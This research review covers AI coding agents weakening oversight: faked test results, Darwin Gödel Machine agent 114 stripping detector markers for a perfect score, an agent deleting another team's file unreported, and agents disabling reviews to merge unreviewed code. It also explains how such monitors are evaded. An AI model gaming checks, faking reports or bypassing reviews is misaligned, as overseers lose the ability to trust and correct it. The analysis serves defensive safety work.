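| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report on the tracker by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

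Whether today's agents cheat depends heavily on which one a team uses. A team that gives its repairs to the model at the bottom of the table should expect far more cheating than a team that uses the model at the top.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than disabling a check. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That is reckless, but the agent didn't weaken any oversight code. The rate for removing safety checks could be higher or lower than the overall cheating rate.

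In July 2026, the UK's AISI found little sign that a better grasp of code leads to better behaviour, which the objection at the start of this section assumes. All five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers suspected the way developers had trained it. Five models are too few to rule out a link. But if training is the main cause, a model could understand what a check is for and still remove it, because removing checks had been rewarded in training.

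### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In one well-documented experiment, a coding agent disabled a check on its own behaviour and got a perfect score. The agent, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), improves itself by rewriting its own code. It makes a change and measures the result, because proving in advance that a change will help is impossible in practice for most changes.

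The system starts with one simple agent, made up of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on benchmark tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

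The archive also keeps agents with low scores, since a poor version may lead to a good one later. The score still makes some agents much more likely to have descendants.

Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved by the best agent rose from 20% to 50%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The gains carried over to a newer model. When the researchers later swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19% of tasks with the original program and 59.5% with the evolved one.

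#### The faked test results

When the record of a task grew very long, the agents' language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the model wrote that six tests on part of Django had all passed in 0.001 seconds, though it had run none of them. It also described what each test had verified and explained why such a short time was to be expected.

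The log containing these false results then became part of the model's input at the next step, so the agent continued as though its changes had passed, according to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. Several of the researchers worked at the company.

To test whether the system could fix this problem itself, the researchers ran it for another 150 rounds with a new score that measured how well each agent avoided faking tool use. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to two points per task. It earned the first point if its log showed no faked tool use. If it earned that point, it could earn the second by actually using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

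To detect faked tool runs, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A hidden function then searched for those markers in the text the model wrote. If it found any, the model must have been imitating the record of a real tool run. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers.

#### The agent with the perfect score

One of the two agents that stood out, number 96 in the archive, scored 1.67 by honest means. Its ancestors had first improved the recording of tool use, which made fakes easier to spot, and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed result from the text if no tool had run.

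Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original program. One of them removed the markers, so the log contained none for the model to copy, and the hidden function had nothing to find. The model could still fake its test results, but the score no longer showed it.

The edit looked more like a tidy-up than sabotage, and a hurried reviewer could easily have approved it. The old code had recorded each tool's name, input and result with a marker beside each one. The new code recorded the same three things in a neater structure without markers, under a comment that read "Use structured format instead of text markers".

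It is unclear whether the model was trying to defeat the detector. It couldn't see the function that searched for markers, so it may only have been reorganising the log, although it ignored an explicit instruction. Whatever the model intended, the search would have favoured the edit because it scored highly, just as GenProg's search kept patches that broke the PHP test runner.

The two cases also share a design fault, since both graders relied on output from code that the repair could change. Zhang and colleagues hid their detector from the agent, and found that cheating was more frequent when they left it visible. But hiding the detector was not enough, because it depended on markers written by the agent's own program, which the agent could edit.

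### How the record of changes exposed it

The researchers found the problem because the archive keeps a history of every agent, including which agent it came from and which lines of code changed. They could trace agent 114 back through its two changes and see that the lines that wrote the markers had been removed. They could not have found this from the score alone, since a complete fix would also have earned 2.0. Sakana AI says this history let the team catch the problem quickly.

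The agents also had no access to the archive. They could rewrite their own program, but not the code that maintained the archive or chose which agents would have descendants. An agent with access could have damaged the history too, by accident or on purpose.

A record of changes helps only if someone reads it. This team had good reason to read theirs because they were studying faked tool use, had at most 150 new agents to consider, and saw one of them reach a perfect score suspiciously fast. An engineer whose agents make thousands of edits a week would not know so easily where to look.

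Some newer systems also edit themselves more often. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. An archive that saved only the finished version of each agent could miss a check that the agent removed during a task and restored before the end.

### Careless deletions and rewarded ones

CodeStory's SymPy patch and agent 114 both passed by silencing a check, but a better model would probably help more with mistakes like the SymPy patch than with mistakes like agent 114's.

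In the SymPy case, both the bad repair and the human fix passed the tests, so an agent that understood the bug could have corrected the check and still passed. The same was true of libtiff's tests. The objection is strongest here, because a model that understands more code should find the correct repair more often. The fall in wrong patches since GenProg suggests that this has happened.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent lost points each time the detector caught the fault. Disabling the detector therefore raised the score as much as fixing the fault completely, and took much less work.

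Suppose an agent reports that it has finished 80 out of 100 tasks, but it made up the test results for 10 of them. A monitor detects this and counts those 10 as failures. The agent may now edit its own program, including the monitor, to raise its score.

| Change to the program | Tasks counted as finished | Tasks really finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 |
| Finish 5 of the 10 faked tasks properly | 75 | 75 |
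| Finish all 10 properly | 80 | 80 |
| Switch off the monitor | 80 | 70 |

Switching off the monitor scores higher than the partial improvement and the same as the complete one. If the agent had never made up any results, the monitor would have had nothing to catch, and the score would be 80 with or without it. A careless edit could still delete the monitor, but the score wouldn't push the search towards that edit. The pressure to remove a monitor is therefore strongest when it is catching real faults.

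*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally. If an agent can redesign its own program, any guardrail or permission check inside that program becomes one more thing to optimise. A more capable model may make this worse, because it is better at working out which lines lower its score.

Repeated edits raise the risk. Suppose each edit independently has a 0.8% chance of disabling a check, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, used here only for illustration. Over 150 edits, the number of rounds in the Darwin Gödel Machine's second experiment, the chance that at least one disables the check is about 70%. At 4.1% per edit, it is over 99%. A person who asks for a single repair would usually be safe at either rate. But if a self-improving system makes one such edit and it raises the score, the system will tend to build later versions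 on it.

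## How can safeguards disappear over many edits with no test failing?

CodeStory's SymPy patch and agent 114's rewritten log each silenced a check within an edit or two, so a careful reader could have noticed the missing check by comparing the code before and after. A program can also lose protection gradually. One edit removes validation code that no test covers, and a later one removes a safeguard that looks unnecessary because another blocks the same harm. The tests pass throughout, and the program may never misbehave in a trial.

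### Ten rounds of improvement

Developers often ask a model to improve the same code several times. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, revise ten secure C and Java programs for ten rounds with no human input. The early versions had about 2 vulnerabilities each, and the last few had about 6. When the researchers asked for a faster version of a function that reserves memory, the model removed the function's bounds checking in the first round.

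*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment of the same kind. The researchers started with 24 short Python and Java programs, each with working defences and 5 to 20 tests. GPT-4o revised every program ten times under each of four kinds of request, which made 96 chains of edits. The researchers counted vulnerabilities with Semgrep, a static analysis scanner that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it.

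After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than at the start. The share was highest when the request was for new features (52.8%) and lowest, though still 28.6%, when it was for better security.

Those figures count vulnerabilities of every severity. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three other models and counted only serious vulnerabilities, the share was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The stricter count probably explains much of the drop, so these results don't show that the other models were safer than GPT-4o.

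These models are all old now, but newer ones also keep editing code that needs no more work. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, took 60 Java programs that were already in good shape and asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to tidy each one ten times. Most of the improvement in quality came in the first round, yet the models left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns. The researchers didn't measure whether any safeguards disappeared. Their result shows only that long chains of needless edits are still common, and so are the chances to lose a safeguard.

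### Why a scanner misses a deleted check

One precaution is to run a scanner after every edit and reject any edit that adds a vulnerability. When Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-Nano, the number of serious vulnerabilities the scanner detected was no higher at the end of any chain of edits than at the start.

A different model, Claude Opus 4.5, also read the first and last version of each program and counted its security weaknesses, including the kind that a scanner has no rule for. By this count, security got worse in 20.8% of the chains that used the scanner, compared with 12.5% of those with no protection.

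An invented example shows what a scanner can miss. This function deletes a user's note from a database:

```
def delete_note(user, note_id):
    if not owns(user, note_id):
        raise PermissionError
    db.execute("DELETE FROM notes WHERE id = ?", (note_id,))
```

Scanners flag code that pastes user input straight into a database command, because an attacker could use the input to run their own commands. The last line follows this rule because it passes the note's number separately from the command. If an edit removes the two lines that check who owns the note, any user can delete anyone's notes. The scanner still reports no problem, because the last line still follows the rule and no other code in the function could match one.

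To catch this, the scanner would need a rule that only a note's owner may delete it, which is specific to this application rather than to Python. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which describes a tool for finding missing permission checks, draws the same distinction, explaining that injection attacks, like the smuggled database commands, need only one definition per programming language, while access rules need one for every application. The tool infers those rules from the application's own code, so it probably works best when other parts of the program still show what the deleted check was for.

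Chen and colleagues describe three real cases that the scanner missed. When asked to simplify some code, the model deleted a function that validated user input before it reached the database. When asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with a block that silently ignored errors. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that skipped the permission check.

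| Protection | Chains with more serious scanner findings | Chains with more hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| The model criticises and rewrites its own work | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Keep an edit only if the tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Keep an edit only if the scanner finds nothing new | 0% | 20.8% |
| Keep an edit only if it passes both | 0% | 12.5% |
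| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

The gate that relied on tests alone did worst on hidden weaknesses, but this doesn't show that tests or scanners make code less safe. The percentages fit 96 chains per method, so the scanner's result is 20 chains, against 12 with no protection. A gap that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The researchers suggest that clean scans encouraged the model to attempt larger rewrites, but their figures don't support this. The total amount of code changed was almost the same with the scanner (about 71,300 lines) as without it (about 72,000). The safer conclusion is that neither tests nor a scanner helped prevent hidden weaknesses.

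### Locking the code that matters

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the system in the last row, keeps a list of the parts of a program that matter for security and rejects edits that remove them. Chen and colleagues call each item on the list a semantic anchor.

The system finds some anchors by name, such as functions that begin with `validate_` or `sanitize_`. It finds others by starting from a dangerous operation, such as opening a file, and tracing back to any function that checks the user's input first. This catches checks with unusual names, such as `isSafePath`. The system also looks for typical defensive code, such as a line that raises a permission error, and applies rules for each type of task, such as requiring a program that handles files to always work out where a path really leads.

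Every edit then has to meet four conditions. The tests must pass, the scanner must find no new serious vulnerabilities, the edit must stay under a size limit, and the important anchors must still be there. If a critical anchor is missing, the system rejects the edit at once. If a less important one is missing, the model has to try again or gets a warning. The model can move a protected check elsewhere in the program, but only if the new version gives the same protection. After a rejection, the model receives a report of what it broke, and the system saves the lesson for later rounds.

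With all of this in place, hidden weaknesses increased in only 2 of 96 chains (2.1%). The drop from 12 to 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the count relies on one model's reading of the code, and the researchers confirmed only the three example cases by hand. They also didn't measure hidden weaknesses with individual parts of the system switched off, so it isn't clear how much the anchors, the size limit and the saved lessons each contributed to the improvement.

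The protection also had a price. The model completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% when every edit went through.

In the note-deleting example, an anchor on the line `raise PermissionError` would block the edit that removed it. But if an edit made the `owns` function always return `True`, that line and the function's name and inputs would stay the same, so an anchor that only matched text might not detect the change. Anchors can also weaken over time. If edits keep violating an anchor and the system eventually accepts one, it lowers the anchor's priority or turns it into a warning. This clears out obsolete anchors, but repeated attempts could weaken a useful one in the same way.

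### When one safeguard covers for another

Engineers often protect against a serious harm with several overlapping safeguards, so that if one fails, another still works. This is called defence in depth. Its drawback is that losing one safeguard usually has no visible effect. A masked deletion is the removal of a safeguard while another still blocks the same harm.

Human organisations have the same problem. According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's 1997 article of the same name, constant pressure to save money and effort wears down overlapping defences without anyone noticing, until a normal event causes an accident.

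*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured this in agents that edit their own harness. In one of its two test environments, a simulated set of everyday apps called AppWorld, the agent had notes containing login details for the apps. In some tasks (trap tasks), the note for the app it needed held another user's login, which worked but was never required for the task. The agent had four written rules for avoiding misuse of that login, and the researchers measured how often misuse occurred under all 16 combinations of the rules, from all four to none.

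| Rule | What it did | Misuse with only this rule |
|---|---|---|
| AUTH | Labelled each note with its owner's name | 0% |
| VERIFY | Allowed a noted login only if it matched the user's own | 0.8% |
| CAUTION | Allowed only logins that belonged to the user | 16.7% |
| PROFILE | Required a check of the account after logging in | 41.7% |
| *No rules* | | *69.2%* |

These figures are for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the experiments. The figure for PROFILE is too high because the rule requires an account check that the audit counted as misuse. With all four rules, there was no misuse.

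In the other environment, OpsSim, the agent cleared out old entries from a simulated online service and could delete one that was still in use. OpsSim also had four rules. The most important, CONFIRM, required the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it.

### Margin

A harness counts as protected if the agent causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. The margin is the smallest number of further safeguards whose loss would let the harm through:

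*m*(*T*) = min { |*T* ∖ *T*′| : *T*′ ⊆ *T* and *h*(*T*′) > 0.05 }

Here *T* is the current set of safeguards, *T*′ is the set that remains after some deletions, |*T* ∖ *T*′| is the number deleted, and *h*(*T*′) is the rate of harm with only *T*′ in place. The formula gives the smallest number of deletions that would push the rate of harm above 5%.

Suppose an agent that deletes old files has two rules. It must ask the owner before deleting a file, and it may delete files only from its own folder.

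| Rules in place | Harm on trap tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0% | 2 |
| Ask the owner | 1% | 1 |
| Own folder only | 2% | 1 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 |

With both rules in place, deleting either one leaves harm below 5%, so it takes two deletions to expose the files and the margin is 2. If an edit removes the folder rule, the margin falls to 1, but harm rises only from 0% to 1%. A gate that tests the new version on four trap tasks then has about a 4% chance of detecting any harm. If the next edit removes the other rule, that chance rises to about 97%. A gate like this will probably detect the loss of the last safeguard but miss earlier losses.

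The real AppWorld harness also started with a margin of 2, because deleting both AUTH and VERIFY raised misuse to 5.8%. Masked deletions caused new harm in about 1.6% of trap tasks, while deletions that left the harness unprotected did so in 42.2%. A typical batch had about four trap tasks, so checking them for harm would have caught a masked deletion only about 6% of the time.

### Losing safeguards by chance

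The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gate rules. They planted the edits in 393 of these loops, proposing in each round to delete one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random. The gate then compared the old and new versions on a batch of tasks. Most loops ran for up to eight rounds with 40 tasks per batch.

The simplest gate, called greedy, keeps an edit if the new version solves more tasks than the old one. An agent's results vary from run to run, so an edit that changes nothing will sometimes score higher by luck. The greedy gate accepted such edits about 40% of the time.

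In AppWorld the safeguards had little effect on task success, so most of the outcomes depended on chance. The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Five of its six loops ended unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left.

A stricter gate applies a statistical test to the tasks on which the two versions got different results. It accepts the edit only if the new version won more of these tasks than coin flips would explain. If the new version won three and lost none, the probability of that from coin flips is 1 in 8, which is above the usual 5% limit, so the gate rejects the edit. If it won five and lost none, the probability is 1 in 32, and the gate accepts the edit.

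This paired gate accepted only 4% of the deletions in AppWorld, and none of its six loops lost protection. But it also accepted an edit that truly raised task success by 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. The risk of wrongly accepting a deletion also grows over many rounds. The researchers projected that a loop with the paired gate would have a 19% chance of being unprotected by round 64 and a 77% chance by round 200.

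### Losing safeguards because they cost something

A statistical test can't protect a safeguard if removing it truly raises the score. Asking an owner for permission takes a step, and an agent with few steps may run out before it finishes. When OpsSim allowed only three steps per task, the DeepSeek agent solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four rules and 100% with none. Under this limit, 7 of 12 DeepSeek loops and all 6 GPT-6.1 Sol loops lost protection despite the paired gate. The gate worked correctly, because the deletions did help the agent finish its tasks.

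The researchers then varied how much CONFIRM reduced task success. They allowed a fourth step so that the rules did not lower the score, and had the owner fail to reply in some tasks so that only CONFIRM did. When CONFIRM reduced task success by 3 percentage points, none of the six paired loops lost protection. At 8 points one did, and at 15 points all six did.

A larger batch of tasks can leave harnesses less protected, even though it usually makes a test more trustworthy. When CONFIRM lowered the score by 15 points, all six harnesses stayed protected with a batch of 20 tasks, but none did with 40.

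If a safeguard lowers the score by 15 percentage points, removing it should win about 3 extra tasks in a batch of 20. Under the coin-flip rule, three wins and no losses has a probability of 1 in 8, so the gate rejects the deletion. In a batch of 40, removing it should win about 6 extra tasks. Six wins and no losses has a probability of 1 in 64, so the gate accepts the deletion. The larger batch measures the safeguard's effect on the score more accurately, but the score doesn't include the safeguard's benefit.

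An approximate formula gives the general pattern:

*z* = *g*√*n* / *σ*

*P*(greedy gate accepts) ≈ Φ(*z*)

*P*(paired gate accepts) ≈ Φ(*z* − 1.64)

Here *g* is the average gain in task success from the deletion, *n* is the number of tasks in the batch, and *σ* measures how much the gain varies between tasks. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If deleting a safeguard doesn't change average task success, *g* is zero, and the greedy gate accepts the deletion about 50% of the time and the other gate about 5%, whatever the batch size. In practice the greedy figure is lower because that gate rejects ties. If deleting the safeguard raises average task success, *z* grows with the square root of the batch size, so larger batches make both gates more likely to accept the deletion.

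The clean split between 20 and 40 tasks was partly luck, since the team's simulation had predicted that about two of the six 20-task loops would lose protection. The direction of the effect is more certain because the team predicted it before running the loops. Results from batches of 120 tasks also fitted the pattern, with five of six harnesses losing protection even when CONFIRM reduced the score by only 3 points. However, those batches contained repeated tasks, which made the gate's confidence estimates too high.

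Small batches are still not a good safety measure. They protect a safeguard only because the gate can't detect the gain from removing it, and the gate misses useful improvements for the same reason.

### The same harness under a weaker model

A masked deletion does no damage until something else changes, such as the model. One loop used a stricter version of the greedy gate that also rejected any edit that caused new harm on a trap task in the batch. The gate accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only VERIFY. The final harness looked safe with DeepSeek, which misused a login in 1 of 40 runs.

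The researchers then ran the same harness with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, and it misused logins in 23 of 40 runs. It had misused logins in no runs with all four original rules, and in 24 of 40 with no rules. VERIFY alone was therefore almost useless for Qwen3-30B, which relied mainly on AUTH. The two rules had seemed interchangeable only because DeepSeek could follow either one.

Teams do switch to cheaper models, so this could happen. But Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, and no sensible team would use it for this work. With two more capable models, the same harness led to misuse in 2 of 40 runs (GPT-6 Luna) and 0 of 40 (GPT-6.1 Sol). These results are good evidence that a harness can depend on one model's usual behavior without anyone noticing, but not that switching to a better model is dangerous.

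A harness can also become less safe without losing any rules. In three runs, GEPA, an existing tool that rewrites an agent's prompts to raise its score, kept every safety rule word for word. But in two of those runs, it turned the label on each stored login into an instruction to use that login. DeepSeek still obeyed the safety rules, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other. Both harnesses would have passed a check that the safety rules were still present. Three GEPA runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

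### Audits, frozen text and removing each layer

The most direct remedy is a harm audit, which runs each new version on many trap tasks and rejects it if it causes harm. A second is to freeze the safety text so that edits can't change it. A third is to test each new version with each safeguard missing in turn, and accept it only if the agent stays protected every time. This borrows from mutation testing, which plants faults in code to see whether the tests fail.

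The table compares gates in AppWorld, with six loops for each. All of the final harnesses came from loops that used DeepSeek.

| Gate | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, with about 4 trap tasks audited per batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, with an audit of 120 trap runs | 0 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
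| Greedy, with each layer removed in turn | 0 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The large audit kept every harness safe with the current model, but it didn't stop edits from removing spare safeguards. Five of its six final harnesses had a margin of 1. Where there are no spare safeguards, an audit like this may be enough. In a version of OpsSim where each danger had exactly one rule against it, the large audit rejected all 23 deletions that would have passed the greedy gate.

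A gate that removes each layer in turn catches the loss one step earlier. In the invented file example, if an edit deletes the folder rule, the gate tests what would happen if the owner rule failed too. Harm would be 60%, so the gate rejects the edit even though the new version is safe as it stands. The gate needs 30 runs per safeguard, and that many runs can still give a misleading result, which is partly why four of the six final harnesses still had a margin of only 1. It can also miss an edit that weakens a rule without deleting it.

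Freezing the essential rule reduces ordinary task performance much less than removing each layer in turn. In the three-step version of OpsSim, where the rules made ordinary tasks harder to complete, both methods kept all six loops protected. The agent solved 95% of ordinary tasks when CONFIRM alone was frozen. Removing each layer in turn also preserved other rules that hindered the agent, and it solved only 65%. But freezing requires someone to know which rule is essential, and the rest of the harness can still undermine the frozen part. In one AppWorld loop with frozen safety text, the model added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

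If a team knows which safeguards matter, freezing them is probably the best first step. Removing each layer in turn is more useful for checking whether the team has identified the right safeguards.

### From planted deletions to real code

The researchers planted the deletions in most loops, so their results show how gates respond to a proposed deletion, not how often an agent would propose one. In the other 18 loops, a model wrote its own edits to make the harness cheaper. It rarely deleted a rule but often weakened one. Of the ten edits to safety text that the gates accepted, seven relaxed a check. The model proposed one version of PROFILE that required the agent to check an account only if it already doubted who owned it. With that version as the only rule, misuse was 63%, compared with 38% for the original wording.

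The experiments also covered only two environments, each with one kind of harm and four rules. Strong models often avoid a harm without being told to. In a simulated customer-service test, DeepSeek asked for confirmation before all 136 changes even after the researchers removed the rule requiring it.

The biggest gap for oversight code is that these safeguards were written instructions, which no program enforced. Masking should work the same way in code, because it depends only on overlap. If two permission checks both block the deletion of `payroll.db`, removing either one changes no test result. The danger from switching models should carry over less, since an ordinary coded check does the same thing whichever model the agent uses. (A monitor that is itself a language model is an exception.)

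Code can also become unsafe when the rules around it change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models optimise programs that checked a user's permission before every action. One way to save work was to reuse an earlier decision until the user's access token, a kind of digital pass, changed. This passed every test. The researchers then introduced rules under which permission could end without the token changing. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now allowed unauthorised actions, while the original programs, which checked every time, all remained correct.

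The researchers chose a rule change that remembered decisions would not reflect, so that failure rate is not typical. Programs optimised by Qwen3 Coder also stayed correct. Still, the repeated checks had looked redundant under the old rules, and no test written for those rules could have shown why the checks would matter later.

Edits that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, give the example of one update that adds Bob to a trusted group and another that adds a bank account to the things the group can use. Bob can access the account only when both updates are in place. In a simulated banking environment, 22 of 157 pairs of updates were unsafe together even though each update had passed on its own. In a broader set of tasks, 19 of 1,243 pairs were. The researchers also found 18 sets of three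 updates that were unsafe together even though each update and each pair was safe. A gate that checks each edit separately will miss these failures, and the number of combinations grows too fast for a team to test them all.

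## How often does self-repair weaken oversight without anyone noticing?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often AI repairs weaken oversight code in deployed systems. The experiments on eroding harnesses mostly used planted deletions, and the cheating benchmarks used tasks that researchers chose, so their rates don't apply to ordinary work. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, made the closest field measurement by searching records of real coding sessions for agents that weakened the checks on their own work.

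### Transluce's 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) examined about 8,600 coding-agent sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's internal use.

Transluce looked for what it calls monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. These processes include automated tests that run before the agent can save a change, required reviews by a person or another agent, and confirmation prompts.

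A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session. It listed the checks that applied to the agent's work, looked for anything the agent had done to weaken one, and then looked for permission to do so. An instruction to skip a particular review counted as permission, but a general request to hurry did not. Switching a check off counted as weakening it even if the agent told the user or switched it back on later. Repairing a faulty test did not count as weakening it, as long as the test could still detect the fault it was written for.

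The judge called a case severe if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching a project's main version, or if the conduct was flagrant, such as inventing a record of an approval. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether it should stand. This helps remove false alarms, but it can't find severe cases that the judge missed. The judge also had to answer "not severe" whenever the evidence was unclear, so the severe rate for these sessions is more likely to be too low than too high.

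| Sessions | Number judged | Any weakening | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (public) | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The headline figure of 1.9% covers only the public sessions, although one sentence in the article's conclusion applies it to all sessions. Pooling both groups would give about 1.1%, but that average describes neither group well. The rate of severe cases, reported as 0.0% of 3,671 sessions, means there was at most one.

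The gap between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance. Transluce's staff may have given their agents different tasks, used different models, or had fewer checks that an agent could weaken. Whatever the reason, the rate in one group of users is a poor estimate of the rate in another.

### What the agents did

In one severe case, the agent removed the requirement that a reviewer approve changes to a project's main version, merged its own unreviewed change, and then restored the requirement. The merge automatically released the new code to a live test system. Anyone who checked the project's settings afterwards would have found the requirement in place.

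Other agents turned off an automatic code check for two whole folders, or wrote log entries that only an independent agent was supposed to write. One agent, told to coordinate the work and leave the coding to others, deleted the trigger for a rule that stopped it from coding.

In the less serious, more routine cases, an agent might skip the automated checks on a change but then submit it for human review, so a person still had a chance to catch any mistake.

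Transluce found that the severe cases often came from overeagerness. Before disabling a check, agents often reasoned that doing so was "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially if they thought the change was minor. They also frequently dismissed failing tests as unrelated to their work and seldom confirmed this.

### Limits of the 1.9% figure

One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases. That user's sessions contained detailed rules about code review, which may explain the high count, because an agent given more rules can break more of them. Without those 41 cases, the severe rate would still be at least 1.1%.

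Many other sessions count toward the total even though they contained no check for the agent to weaken. If only 1,000 of the 4,990 public sessions had contained a check, for example, the severe rate among those sessions would have been 9.5%. Including sessions without checks also makes the raw rate a bad way to compare teams, since a team with no checks would have a rate of 0%.

Omissions were hard to detect. If an agent never starts a required review, the record contains no suspicious command, and the judge has to read the whole session to notice it's missing. The judge also couldn't see the full codebase, so it often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. Some users may not have minded the agent bypassing safeguards. One asked for more changes after the agent had repeatedly overridden the project's protections, which might mean the user found the overrides convenient.

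The results don't show which models behave best, because people used different models for different work. The 1.9% mostly describes Claude Opus 4.6, which was used in nearly four-fifths of the public sessions and is now several releases old.

### Why self-repair could be better or worse

The rate for self-repair could be much lower than 1.9%. Most coding sessions include several changes, so a rate per session overstates the rate per repair. Many of the agents Transluce caught had skipped a check only once, which left it working for the next change, whereas a bad repair to oversight code removes the protection from every later action until someone fixes it. Transluce also counted cases that the agent disclosed or the user noticed, but this section is about cases that nobody notices.

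But the rate could also be much higher. An agent asked to repair a safety check always has a check it could weaken and permission to edit it. It can also weaken the check by mistake, as CodeStory's agent apparently did with SymPy. Transluce instructed the judge not to call a case severe if the agent sincerely believed something false, such as that a narrower check was equivalent to the original. That is reasonable in a study of misbehaviour, but a monitor lets through just as much when an agent breaks it by accident.

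### What AI-written changes do to tests

Studies of pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject, offer more evidence. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of a coding agent's involvement with 95,759 that didn't, from the same 391 Java projects.

The results are fairly reassuring. Within the same project, and for changes of similar size, pull requests with agent involvement were less likely than human ones to delete tests, with an odds ratio between 0.51 and 0.77 depending on the type of change. If 10% of the human pull requests deleted a test, for example, about 5% to 8% of the comparable agent ones would. The agent pull requests were also less likely to modify existing tests and more likely to add new ones. When they did modify tests, they more often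 added comparisons with expected results.

This is evidence that agents don't routinely delete tests to get their changes accepted. However, developers also worked on these pull requests and may have restored tests that an agent deleted. The study also covers tests in general, few of which are likely to test a monitor or permission check.

A test can also lose its value without anyone deleting it. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair tests that failed, but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the program's new behaviour. The agents responded to failures, and these tests produced none. A repaired monitor could have the same problem if its old tests keep passing but don't cover what it is now supposed to block.

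### How often agents touch checks at all

No study reports what share of AI-written changes affect oversight code. The closest studies count security changes, or changes to tests or the files that control automatic testing.

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined the files that determine which tests run when someone proposes a change and what must happen before a release. Of 33,580 pull requests by AI agents, 2,383 changed at least one such file. Maintainers merged 67.8% of those pull requests, compared with 71.8% of the rest.

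Ghaleb concludes that these changes are as reliable as the agents' ordinary code, because the automatic runs succeeded about equally often (75.6% and 74.9%). This measure has a serious flaw for judging oversight, because a run also succeeds if the agent removes a failing test from the list of tests to run. Three of the five agents had significantly higher success rates when they changed these files, but the rates don't show whether the agents took more care, the changes were simpler, or fewer checks ran afterwards.

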